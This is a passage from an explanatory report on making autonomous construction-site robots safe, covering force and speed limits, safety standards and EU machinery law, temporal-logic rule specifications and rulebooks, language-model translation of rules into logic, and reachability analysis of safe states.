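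To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body part as a spring of stiffness $k$. Pushing the spring until the force reaches $F_{max}$ takes an energy of $F_{max}^2/(2k)$. A collision at speed $v$ supplies $\tfrac12\mu v^2$, where $\mu$ combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part, $m_r$ and $m_h$. Setting the two energies equal gives

$$v_{max}=\frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \frac1\mu=\frac1{m_r}+\frac1{m_h}.$$

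A carrier loaded with plasterboard is so much heavier than a worker that $\mu$ is close to $m_h$. For a lower leg, the 2016 document gives an effective mass of 75 kg and a stiffness of 60 N/mm, so keeping the contact force to 260 N limits the carrier to 0.12 m/s. At that speed, it would take more than eight minutes to travel 60 m. Force limiting therefore suits light arms but not the carrier, which has to avoid contact altogether.

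A calculation like this treats the body as a simple spring, so testers also measure the force and pressure of contact. They place an instrument where the robot could hit or trap somebody and run the real program with the real tool and load. The instrument has a spring that imitates the stiffness of the body part, a rubber pad that imitates soft tissue, and a sensor that records the force. Pressure-sensitive film shows whether an edge concentrated the force. Hartmann and colleagues trace these measurements to Annex N of the new Part 2. A different gripper or a sharper workpiece requires a new test, which is another reason to certify the application rather than the robot.

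### How reliably it must stop

A scanner can stop detecting obstacles without warning, and the contacts of a switch can weld together so that it no longer cuts the power. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by how often they may fail in a way that leaves people unprotected. The grades, called performance levels, run from a to e. Level c allows fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours, level d fewer than one, and level e fewer than one per ten million hours. One carrier running nonstop would take 114 years to reach a million hours, but a fleet of 1,000 would take six weeks.

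Few single parts are that dependable, so designers use two channels, either of which can stop the machine, and have the controller check both. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens emergency stop that ends in two contactors, heavy switches that can each cut the power. The controller detects at least 99% of dangerous failures by checking that both have opened. The parts that detect and process the button press contribute about six dangerous failures per billion hours.

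Two channels protect people only if they don't fail together. Suppose each contactor fails dangerously once in a million hours, and one in ten of those failures has a cause, such as water in the cabinet, that disables both. Shared causes alone then disable both contactors once in ten million hours. That is a tenth as often as a single contactor fails, but two independent contactors would fail together far less often still. Ding and colleagues use 10% as a conservative figure for the share of failures that disable both channels.

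Neural networks fit this scheme badly because it was designed for parts that fail at random at a known rate. A network that fails to detect a crouching worker in a certain light will fail on the same image every time. A second copy would fail on it too, and even a different network may do so if both were trained on similar images. The controller can check whether a contactor has opened, but it has no comparable way to check whether the network has missed a person.

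Camera systems also miss people far more often than level d allows dangerous failures. A system that missed one person in 10,000 would have an excellent score on most image tests, but if the carrier met ten people an hour, it would miss somebody about every 1,000 hours. Not every miss would cause an injury, but level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Tests can rarely run long enough to demonstrate such a low rate. Designers therefore tend to use cameras and networks for navigation and leave the protective stop to a certified laser scanner, which can measure that something is 2 m away without having to recognise it.

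### Excavators and walking robots

Autonomous excavators fall under ISO 17757 (second edition, 2019), the standard for autonomous and semi-autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. It relies heavily on defining a zone for autonomous work and controlling who enters it, which is easier at a mine than on a building site shared by several companies. Bedrock's excavators depend on detecting people instead.

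Robots that balance violate a basic assumption of most machinery standards, that a machine is safe once its power is off. Ding and colleagues at Siemens explored how far certification could go for such a robot. They had a Unitree G1 humanoid move cubes between two stations in a small cell with a light curtain across the open side. When somebody broke the curtain, certified equipment sent a stop command by radio, and the robot had to stop and stay balanced. It also had to do this if the radio link failed, and it could not resume until a person reset the system.

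Ordinary methods could assess everything until the stop command left the safety controller. Inside the robot, a computer without a safety rating passed the command to the software that keeps the machine upright. That software has no known failure rate, so the stop as a whole has no performance level. The robot also had its own lidar, a laser distance sensor, to stop it short of obstacles, but Ding and colleagues left the sensor out of the safety case because they could not show how reliable it was.

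ISO has been drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. As of August 2026, Ding and colleagues knew of no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids. In September, Jin (2026) reported in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* on the first international standard for walking robots, which covers tests of task performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles.

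China has adopted six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, about half a strolling pace. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) calls this both a red line for safety and a recommended maximum. Most of the other figures in the article are performance targets, such as picking up rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time. A speed limit alone also doesn't specify how close a person must be before it applies. Even at 0.5 m/s, the carrier needs a gap of 1.6 m from an approaching worker, and a humanoid in mid-step may take longer to stop. A limit on walking speed also doesn't restrict how fast the arms swing.

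### European law from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation binds anyone who sells machinery in the EU, whichever standards they follow. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to Article 54 in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for the cybersecurity requirements to be delayed until December 2027, but an amendment that July did not change the timetable. Some notices, such as Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026) from October, still give 14 January, which was the date in the law before it was corrected.

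Under the regulation, manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must always examine safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The carrier's manufacturer can do its own assessment if the carrier detects people with an ordinary certified scanner, but the outside body has to examine the detection system if that system keeps learning as the carrier drives around the site.

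A network that finished learning in the factory is harder to classify, because its behaviour no longer obviously evolves. If it were sold separately as a device for detecting people, it would at least belong to a second group. Manufacturers in this group can avoid outside assessment only by following a recognised standard that covers the requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the regulation does not yet have such standards for AI. For now, manufacturers may use standards recognised under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

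The regulation also requires a machine to stay within its defined task and area of movement. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. An autonomous vehicle must either work inside a protected enclosure or detect people and obstacles, and some need both. Where remote supervision is relevant, the vehicle may not run without it. The supervisor can stop the vehicle, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see the area, directly or through a camera. A supervisor could therefore move the carrier out of an escape route, but would need some other way to learn that the fire alarm had gone off.

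The July 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. The Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply to machines directly. Instead, the European Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation, and the amending text on EUR-Lex requires the new rules to apply by 2 August 2028. Two trade unionists, Ståhl and Romani (2026), object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that workers will face uncertainty until then. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person, with no record that would let the driver find out why.

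The limbo is less complete than that example suggests. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply from January 2027, and machines with self-evolving behaviour will have to record the decisions of their safety software and keep the data for a year. But the regulation reserves those records for showing the authorities that a machine complies, so the driver in the example would gain no right to see them. According to the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), the British government expects the effect to be small for now, because few machines use AI for safety in a way that counts as high-risk. The regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland, and Great Britain plans to align its own rules with it.

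### What a compliant carrier can still do wrong

A separation distance is valid only for the measured braking performance. If plaster dust on the floor cut the carrier's braking to 0.5 m/s², it would need 3 s and 2.25 m to stop from top speed, and the protective separation distance would grow from 4.4 m to 8 m. EU law requires safe braking under all the ground conditions the manufacturer allows for. A manufacturer can therefore comply by allowing only clean floors, which leaves the site operator responsible for keeping the corridor swept.

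A performance level measures how reliably a machine stops once its sensors trigger a stop. It doesn't measure whether stopping was right or what happens next. The forklift in the bottled-water warehouse stopped and then restarted with a man under its forks. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a deliberate action to restart a machine. It lets automatic machines restart by themselves if that creates no hazard, so somebody has to judge whether a restart would be hazardous.

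The regulation requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt autonomous machines so that they respond to people "adequately and appropriately" and communicate what they are about to do. A carrier that follows a worker down a whole corridor at exactly the permitted distance probably fails this requirement. But an inspector could not prove this from the carrier's log, because the regulation sets no distance or time at which following becomes inappropriate.

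## Writing acceptable behaviour as rules a machine can check

A program can't check whether the carrier followed the instruction "slow down near people", because the instruction doesn't say how near, how slow or how soon. The legal duty to respond to people appropriately leaves out the same details. A specification supplies them. It states acceptable behaviour precisely enough to check against a recorded run, so an inspector and a manufacturer who look at the same log reach the same verdict.

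### From single moments to whole runs

The simplest specifications are conditions on a single state, such as "the carrier's speed is at most 1.5 m/s", which a program can check against each line of the log separately. Liu's laboratory at the CMU Robotics Institute calls these conditions state-wise constraints. Many site rules concern order or timing instead. For example, after a jam the carrier must stay still until a technician resets it, and after a fire alarm it must eventually leave the corridor. To check rules like these, a program needs more than one line of the log.

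Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. Its most common form, linear temporal logic, starts from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the carrier is stopped". It joins them with the ordinary signs for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, explain the main ones roughly as follows:

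- $\mathbf{G}\,p$ ("always $p$") means that $p$ holds now and at every later moment.
- $\mathbf{F}\,p$ ("eventually $p$") means that $p$ holds now or at some later moment.
- $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ ("$p$ until $q$") means that $q$ holds at some moment and $p$ holds at every moment before it.

The formal "until" is stricter than the everyday word. The rule "stopped $\mathbf{U}$ reset" requires a reset to happen, so if the technician goes home without pressing reset, a carrier that stands still all night breaks the rule. A site would want "weak until" here, a variant that drops that requirement.

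Leaving out part of a specification can also change what a robot does. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a four-legged robot faced a 25 cm gap. The walking program stayed the same, and only the safety software's requirements changed. When the software only had to prevent failure, the simulated robot never completed the jump and left its hind legs on the starting side. When the software also had to get the robot to the far side, the robot jumped but did not land safely. When the specification also required the robot to remain safely on the far side, it crossed, landed and stayed upright, both in simulation and on real hardware.

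### Adding numbers and a score

Signal temporal logic extends the notation to measured quantities and time limits. $\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\,p$, for example, means that $p$ holds at some moment in the next 30 seconds. With $d$ for the distance in metres to the nearest detected person and $v$ for the carrier's speed in metres per second, "slow down near people" can become

$$\mathbf{G}\,(d<4.5\ \rightarrow\ v\le 0.5).$$

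Whenever a person is closer than 4.5 m, the carrier's speed is at most 0.5 m/s. The 4.5 m is the protective separation distance at top speed, rounded up. The carrier needs another rule for people closer than 1.6 m, because even 0.5 m/s is too fast at that distance.

Besides a verdict, the logic gives a score called robustness, which is positive when a run keeps the rule with room to spare and negative when it breaks it. Planning software benefits from the score because a bare yes or no gives it no direction in which to improve. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, set out how to compute it. A comparison such as $v\le 0.5$ scores the margin, $0.5-v$. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score over time and "eventually" the largest.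 Since "if $p$ then $q$" means "not $p$, or $q$", the score of the carrier's rule is

$$\rho=\min_t\ \max\big(d(t)-4.5,\ \ 0.5-v(t)\big).$$

Suppose a person stands 3 m away while the log records speeds of 0.45, 0.48 and 0.53 m/s. The distance term is −1.5 each time. The speed term is 0.05, 0.02 and −0.03, so it is always the larger of the two. Its smallest value is −0.03, so the run violates the rule even though two of the three readings were acceptable.

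The sign of the score is reliable, but its size is harder to interpret because the formula compares metres with metres per second. When the carrier moves at 1.5 m/s with a person 4 m away, the score is −0.5. When it moves at 1.1 m/s with a person 3 m away, the score is −0.6, so the first case looks milder. Measuring distance in centimetres changes the scores to −1 and −0.6, and the second case then looks milder. Dividing each margin by a reference value, such as 4.5 m for distance and 0.5 m/s for speed, removes the units, but somebody still has to choose those values.

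The score also ignores how long a violation lasts. A carrier that reaches 0.53 m/s once gets the same −0.03 as one that holds that speed along the whole corridor. Halder and colleagues found the same problem with two simulated cars that left their lane by the same distance, though only one returned. They add a term for duration, with an adjustable weight. Averaging over time and over rules would be simpler, but it can hide serious violations. In their example, one kind of average gives −50 when one part of a specification scores −100 and another barely passes.

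### A rule that no controller could keep

If someone steps out of a doorway 1 m ahead while the carrier is moving at 1.5 m/s, the score drops to −1 at once. No controller could prevent this, because the carrier needs 0.2 s to react and 1.0 s to brake from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s. The rule should therefore allow 1.2 s for the carrier to slow down.

An obvious way to add it is $\mathbf{G}\,(d<4.5\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,1.2]}\,v\le 0.5)$, but "eventually" is satisfied by a single slow moment. The carrier could touch 0.5 m/s every 1.2 s and speed up in between. If it accelerated as hard as it brakes, it would reach 1.1 m/s each time and never break the rule. A better version uses the operator $\mathbf{H}$, "historically", which looks backwards:

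$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathbf{H}_{[0,1.2]}(d<4.5)\ \rightarrow\ v\le 0.5\big).$$

If somebody has been closer than 4.5 m throughout the last 1.2 s, the robot's speed must now be at most 0.5 m/s. This version depends on steady detection, because a sensor that missed the worker in one frame every second would keep restarting the 1.2 s count, and the limit would never apply. The software therefore has to treat a brief loss of detection as continued presence.

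Even the corrected rule doesn't protect the worker in the doorway. The carrier travels 1.3 m during the 1.2 s allowance, so it would hit a worker standing 1 m ahead after 0.78 s, at 0.92 m/s, without breaking the rule. The rule needs the allowance because the controller can't slow the carrier instantly, so a separate rule must protect the worker by limiting speed before each doorway (to 0.2 m/s at 1 m, by the earlier calculation).

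Draft European rules for automated cars raised a similar difficulty. They required a car to avoid hitting a vehicle cutting in front of it only if that vehicle had been visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) points out that a car tracking the other vehicle's sideways movement could recognise the manoeuvre much earlier. An allowance like this should cover what the machine physically can't do, but a generous one can also excuse poor anticipation.

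### Conflicts between rules

Suppose the fire alarm sounds while the carrier is standing in front of a fire exit, waiting for a worker 1.5 m ahead. The site requires the carrier to keep exits clear and to stay 1.5 m from people. To reach the nearest free space, it has to pass within 1 m of the worker, a gap at which the separation formula allows 0.2 m/s. It has three options:

| Option | Speed above the limit | Exit stays blocked | Shortfall from 1.5 m |
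|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the worker to leave | 0 | 60 s | 0 |
| Creep past at 0.2 m/s | 0 | 10 s | 0.5 m |
| Drive past at 1 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 3 s | 0.5 m |

Every option breaks at least one rule. A programmer could write an exception for this case, but the number of possible exceptions grows faster than the number of rules. Fifteen rules form 105 pairs that might conflict, and 200 rules form 19,900. Halder and colleagues describe listing every combination in advance as cumbersome and often intractable.

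Engineers at the self-driving car company nuTonomy ranked their rules instead. In a rulebook, as Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, define it, each rule $r$ gives a run a number for how badly the run breaks it, with zero for full compliance. Run $x$ is at least as good as run $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ breaks less badly:

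$$x\lesssim y\ \iff\ \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y),\ \text{some } r'>r \text{ has } r'(x)<r'(y).$$

If the site ranks the speed limit first, the exit second and the 1.5 m gap third, creeping past is the best choice. Waiting does better on the gap, but creeping past does better on the exit, which ranks higher. Driving past at 1 m/s comes last, even though it clears the exit soonest. If the site ranks the gap above the exit, the carrier waits.

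With a rulebook, as with a penalty, the planner always gets an answer, because Censi and colleagues treat outcomes as better or worse, never as impossible. The way violations are measured therefore matters. If a speeding rule scores 1 for any speed above the limit, a car that has to exceed the limit briefly scores no worse for going far above it. Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time above the limit by the size of the excess.

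A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. If the site leaves the exit and gap rules unranked, it accepts waiting and creeping equally, and the manufacturer's software chooses between them. This is harmless when the choice is which side of a corridor to use, but not when people are trying to escape a fire. Rules can also share a rank. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) notes that giving every rule the same rank corresponds to the familiar weighted sum, in which saving enough time can outweigh a close pass.

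Under strict ranking, a trivial difference on a high rule outweighs a huge difference on every rule below it, so the carrier would pass much closer to the worker to clear the exit a tenth of a second sooner. Halder and colleagues sort violations into bands, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h counts the same and exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as worse. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) sets a threshold for each rule below which all runs are equally acceptable. It also lets each rule account differently for uncertainty about what people will do next. For the carrier, the contact rule could use the worst case and the lateness rule could use the average.

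### Where the rules come from

Laws and site regulations are the natural starting point. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) lists efforts to put German motorway and intersection rules and the law of the sea into temporal logic. Rules in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) have the same form as the carrier's, "always, if this then that". Legal texts often omit the numbers needed to check a rule. *SanDRA* (2025) makes the German duty to keep a safe distance checkable by adding the distance a car covers during its reaction time to its braking distance, then subtracting the braking distance of the vehicle ahead. For a stationary obstacle, the same calculation gives the carrier's 1.425 m.

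Site managers can also set rules without writing formulas. In *Behavior adaptation for mobile robots via semantic map compositions of constraint-based controllers*, Chen, Hendrikx and colleagues (2023) let managers label areas of a map with one of four behaviours: stop here, drive forward at a given speed, avoid this area, or do not enter. Managers also give the reason for each label, such as safety or progress, and rank the reasons. Control engineers write the software that turns the labels into constraints. A manager could close a floor to the carrier in a minute, but can only use behaviours that the engineers have already built. Chen and colleagues concede that an engineer who tuned the controller directly would probably get more efficient movement.

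Interviews can reveal norms that no regulation covers. A fire marshal knows which door people will run to, and plasterers can say when a machine behind them becomes a nuisance. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) is part of research on turning such norms into rules a machine can reason with. The interviewer still has to press for numbers, so that "Don't follow people around" becomes, for example, "never stay within 3 m behind the same person for more than 10 seconds", which an inspector can check in the robot's log.

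Demonstrations can supply numbers that people find hard to state. Censi and colleagues suggest using data to learn the usual clearance from obstacles, while giving safety rules higher priority so that bad data can't override them. But demonstrations show what people do, which may not be acceptable. A car that learned its speed from human drivers could learn to break the law. Wongpiromsarn describes a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80.

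### Translating sentences into logic

In industry, experts still do most translation into temporal logic by hand, according to *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025). Language models can now do much of it. Schön and colleagues tested translation on three sets of instructions and checked by program whether each result was logically equivalent to the intended formula. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.0% of instructions to a mobile robot, 74.0% of sentences that needed unusual combinations of operators, and 97.2% of commands to a mine rover. GPT-6 Astra came within three percentage points of those scores on each set. Their own much smaller model, which selects from fixed lists of answers, was right on 95.4% of the rover commands. It ran in about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, so it would suit a place without a network, such as a basement.

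The rover result is the closest to a building site, but a language model wrote the 599 test commands, rather than miners. At 97.2% accuracy, about 17 of the commands were translated wrongly. That may be tolerable for a single delivery, but a standing safety rule applies on every run, so an error in translating it affects all of them.

Some errors are hard to notice. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six older models 15 requirements from real software documents to translate. The best model was right 83% of the time on its first attempt. One requirement permitted a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. A typical wrong formula meant "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted", which doesn't forbid the override when either condition holds. The carrier's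 equivalent would be "if nobody is near, full speed is allowed", a rule that a carrier satisfies even if it passes a worker at full speed.

Checking the grammar doesn't catch such mistakes. *Seeing, Saying, Solving* (2025) found that forcing a model to produce only valid formulas gave lower accuracy than showing it the grammar. Asking the user about missing details helps more. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for vague words such as "soon" and sentences with two readings, then asks what the user meant. On flawed requirements, it produced correct formulas in 91.5% to 98.4% of cases, depending on the type of flaw and the test set. General-purpose models that asked their own questions did so in 58.3% to 82.4%. However, the people who answered the questions had at least three years' experience with signal temporal logic, which few site managers have.

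A worked example from Fang and colleagues shows how easily a mistake can survive the tool's questions. After those questions, the requirement is that a signal $x_2$ decrease by 0.5 for 30 seconds, starting when another signal, $x_1$, first exceeds 0.2. The published formula is $\mathbf{F}_{[10,150]}(x_1>0.2)\rightarrow\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(x_2<0.5)$. This formula starts the 30 seconds at the beginning of the run instead of when $x_1$ exceeds 0.2, and it requires $x_2$ to stay below 0.5 instead of decreasing by 0.5.

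Human review is the usual safeguard. For *T3 Planner* (2025), annotators trained in formal methods checked the formulas a model had written. But Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some familiar with formal methods, whether sets of rules would keep a game character safe and let it finish its task. They were right 45% of the time on average and tended to approve faulty rules. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) warns that software will apply a misunderstood formula blindly. Halder and colleagues reply that in practice experts write the formulas or engineers derive them from data. Expertise helps, but specialists missed the error in *ClarifySTL*.

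Asking people to judge runs is safer than asking them to judge formulas. A site manager who can't read $\mathbf{H}_{[0,1.2]}$ can still say whether a carrier that moved at 0.53 m/s near a worker, or one that sped up and slowed down every second, behaved acceptably. If the manager's judgement differs from the formula's result on any of these runs, either the formula is wrong or the manager has an exception in mind that nobody wrote down.

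### Whether a list of rules can be enough

The main objection to this approach is that no list of rules is complete. The carrier whose overhanging board trapped a worker's fingers had broken no rule. Censi and colleagues mention a rule against scaring farm animals, which few engineers would think of before the problem arose.

One response is to make caution the default. Halder and colleagues propose that a safety operator or an automatic check approve any manoeuvre that deliberately breaks a rule. If approval doesn't come, the robot performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. This helps when the robot detects that something is wrong, but it would not have helped with the overhanging board, because every score was positive and nothing triggered the default. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when the robot blocks a fire exit.

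Restricting where and how a robot works reduces the number of rules it needs. nuTonomy used about 15 rules for driving in a limited area, compared with an estimated 200 for full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore. A robot that carries one kind of load along one level corridor needs even fewer. But the smaller set of rules is reliable only while the restrictions hold, so somebody has to check each morning that the corridor still matches the one the rules describe.

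Engineers can fill some of the remaining gaps by revising the rules after an incident. Reports of near misses let them find some of these gaps before anyone is harmed. Revision is risky, though, because a new rule can overturn earlier preferences between runs. Censi and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the rule is added at the bottom of the rulebook, but it can when the rule is inserted higher up. A rule written because somebody got hurt will usually belong near the top, so engineers have to recheck old cases each time they add one.

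These replies weaken the objection without refuting it. Judgement learned from examples has gaps too, and so do robot constitutions, the broad written principles that some developers give to language-directed robots. A missing rule is at least easy to add once somebody notices it. But a manufacturer can't honestly claim that a carrier with a perfect log behaved acceptably in every respect, because the log shows only that the carrier kept the listed rules under the listed conditions.

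### Who decides what is acceptable

Deciding which rules take priority is a moral choice, and engineers can make it without noticing. Censi and colleagues simulated a car that could not avoid a collision. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that were its own fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and had a harder collision with a vehicle coming the wrong way. A manufacturer has an obvious interest in the second ranking because it reduces blame, but the first is better for the people in both vehicles.

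Censi and colleagues conclude that regulators, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate, and leave the rest to manufacturers. On a building site, the law and the standards would then set the separation and force limits, which rank highest. The site manager and the fire marshal would rank exits, closed areas and right of way, because they know the building. The manufacturer could decide on comfort and efficiency. The plasterers, who bear most of the risk, would have no formal say unless the site manager consulted them.

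The numbers in a rule need the same approval as the rule's rank. Raising the carrier's allowance from 1.2 s to 2 s would let the carrier travel another 1.2 m at full speed before it had to brake, even though the change would look like a small technical adjustment.

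## Working out which situations the robot can still get out of safely

Suppose the carrier is 0.5 m from a wall and moving towards it at 1.5 m/s. Even if its brakes acted instantly, it would need 1.125 m to stop, so it would hit the wall 0.38 s later at 1.1 m/s. A program that checks only whether the carrier is touching something would find nothing wrong until the impact. Speed is one thing that can make a collision unavoidable, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) also mentions pointing the wrong way and being too close to something moving.

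### The speed limit near a wall

Let $p$ be the distance to the wall, $v$ the carrier's speed towards it and $a$ its maximum braking. Braking to a stop takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so the carrier covers $v^2/(2a)$. It stops in time if that is no more than $p$, which gives

$$v\le\sqrt{2ap}.$$

With 1 m/s² of braking and 0.5 m of room, the limit is 1 m/s. Doubling the speed takes four times the room.

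The separation formula for an approaching worker already allows for the reaction time $T$, which is 0.2 s for the carrier. With the walking speed and the allowances set to zero, its speed limit becomes

$$v\le\sqrt{(aT)^2+2ap}-aT,$$

which lowers the limit at 0.5 m to 0.82 m/s.

The formula assumes that the carrier holds its speed during those 0.2 s. If the carrier is accelerating at 1 m/s² when the sensor detects the wall, it reaches 1.02 m/s before the brakes act and hits the wall at 0.64 m/s. The state therefore has to include the command the motors are already executing.

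Published safety proofs sometimes skip this arithmetic. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, describes theorems that assume a safe controller exists and then conclude that the robot is safe. By that reasoning, a robot touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light is also safe. Kim also criticises demonstrations that model the robot as if its controller could set its speed directly. Such a robot can stop instantly, so showing that it avoids a wall is little evidence that a carrier needing 1.425 m to stop would do the same.

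### Safe sets and the largest safe set

*Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, defines exactly what a robot needs to stay safe. Let $X$ be the set of states that break no rule.

- A set $S$ is forward invariant under a given controller if every run that starts in $S$ stays in $S$: whenever $x(0)\in S$, also $x(t)\in S$ for all $t\ge 0$.
- A set $S$ is control invariant if, from every starting state in $S$, some sequence of commands within the robot's physical limits keeps it in $S$ for all future time.
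- A safe set is a control invariant set that lies entirely inside $X$.

A safe set can be useless. For example, all the positions in which the carrier stands still without touching anything form a safe set, because the carrier can stay in it by never moving. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) notes that some customers may return such a robot.

The union of two safe sets is also safe, because the robot can follow the plan for whichever set it starts in. The union of all safe sets is therefore the largest safe set, called the viability kernel. A robot that starts in a permitted state outside the kernel will eventually break a rule, whatever it does.

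For a carrier with instant brakes in front of a wall, the kernel contains the states with $v\le\sqrt{2ap}$. A theorem that Nagumo proved in 1942 offers a way to check this. A set with a smooth edge is forward invariant exactly when, at every point on the edge, the state moves into the set or along the edge. Let $h=p-v^2/(2a)$ be the room left over after an emergency stop, so that the edge is where $h=0$. As the carrier approaches the wall, $h$ changes at the rate

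$$\dot h=-v-\frac{v\,\dot v}{a}.$$

Full braking means $\dot v=-a$, which makes the rate zero, so the carrier follows the edge until it stops at the wall. With any weaker braking, $h$ becomes negative and the carrier can no longer stop in time.

A robot can also be in a lost state while standing still, as when a walking robot leans too far. Wabersich and colleagues give the example of a 2 kg weight on top of a 1 m rod, with a motor at the base that can apply at most 3 N·m. The rod must stay within 0.3 radians (17°) of upright. At 0.2 radians, gravity exerts a torque of about 4 N·m, more than the motor can counter, so the rod falls even if it starts at rest. Based on the published figures, only about half of the permitted combinations of angle and turning speed belong to the viability kernel.

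The kernel also depends on what counts as a violation. If the carrier must never touch anybody, the kernel is empty, because the carrier's top speed is 1.5 m/s and a worker who keeps following it at 1.6 m/s will eventually catch it from any starting state. A workable rule is that the carrier must be stationary at the moment of any contact.

### A game against the worst disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing the viability kernel. It grew out of work on pursuit games by the mathematician Rufus Isaacs, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. In the game it solves, one player chooses the robot's commands and tries to avoid a violation, while an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance and tries to cause one. The disturbance covers everything the model leaves uncertain, such as dust on the floor or a worker's next step.

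Isaacs showed how to replace the question of who wins with a score. Here the score is the smallest safety margin that occurs during the run. If the robot can keep it at zero or above against the best possible opponent, the starting state is in the kernel. With $f(x,u,d)$ for the state that follows $x$ after command $u$ and disturbance $d$, Hsu and colleagues write the calculation as

$$V_k(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\},\qquad V_H(x)=g(x).$$

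The computer works backwards from the final time step, $H$:

1. The engineer chooses a margin $g(x)$ that is negative when the state breaks a rule. For the wall, it is the distance $p$.
2. The program covers the possible states with a grid and gives each grid point its own margin as a first score.
3. The program moves back one time step. For each command at each grid point, it finds the disturbance that leads to the lowest score, then picks the command whose worst result is best.
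4. The new score is the smaller of that result and the present margin, because a good future can't undo a present violation.
5. The program repeats the last two steps until the scores stop changing. The points with scores of zero or more form the kernel, and the commands it picked make up the best escape manoeuvre.

Suppose the carrier is again 0.5 m from the wall and moving at 1.5 m/s, with instant brakes, half-second steps and no disturbance. Its first score is 0.5. One step back, coasting leads to −0.25 and full braking to −0.125, so the new score is the higher value, −0.125. The next two rounds give −0.5 and −0.625. The score settles there because the carrier has come to rest, and it equals the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. If the carrier starts at 1 m/s instead, the score settles at exactly zero.

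If the opponent can choose how dusty the floor is, full braking decelerates the robot at anywhere from 0.5 to 1 m/s². The opponent always picks 0.5 m/s², which lowers the speed limit at 0.5 m from 1 to 0.71 m/s.

The opponent can also be a worker who walks at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction. The worker's most dangerous choice is to walk straight at the carrier. If the carrier can only brake, the edge of the kernel is the protective separation distance without its allowances, about 4.1 m at top speed. The formula in the standard therefore solves one simple version of this game.

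An engineer still has to decide how strong an opponent to assume. Allowing for people who run at 3 m/s would raise the 4.1 m to about 6.5 m. Such guarantees hold only under stated operating conditions, so Hsu and colleagues reject the complaint that they promise absolute safety. The alternative is to accept a small probability of failure, which Hsu and colleagues consider suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a car. If one run in 1,000 may fail and the carrier makes 50 deliveries a day, the site should expect a failure about every 20 days.

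The method's main weakness is the size of the grid. For the pendulum, which has two state variables, Wabersich and colleagues used 101 × 201 points and counted only states with a score of at least 0.02 as safe, to allow for numerical error. The calculation took about a minute on a laptop. With six variables and 100 values for each, the grid would have a trillion points, and the calculation would take about 94 years at the same speed per point. Coarser grids and faster computers help, but Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables.

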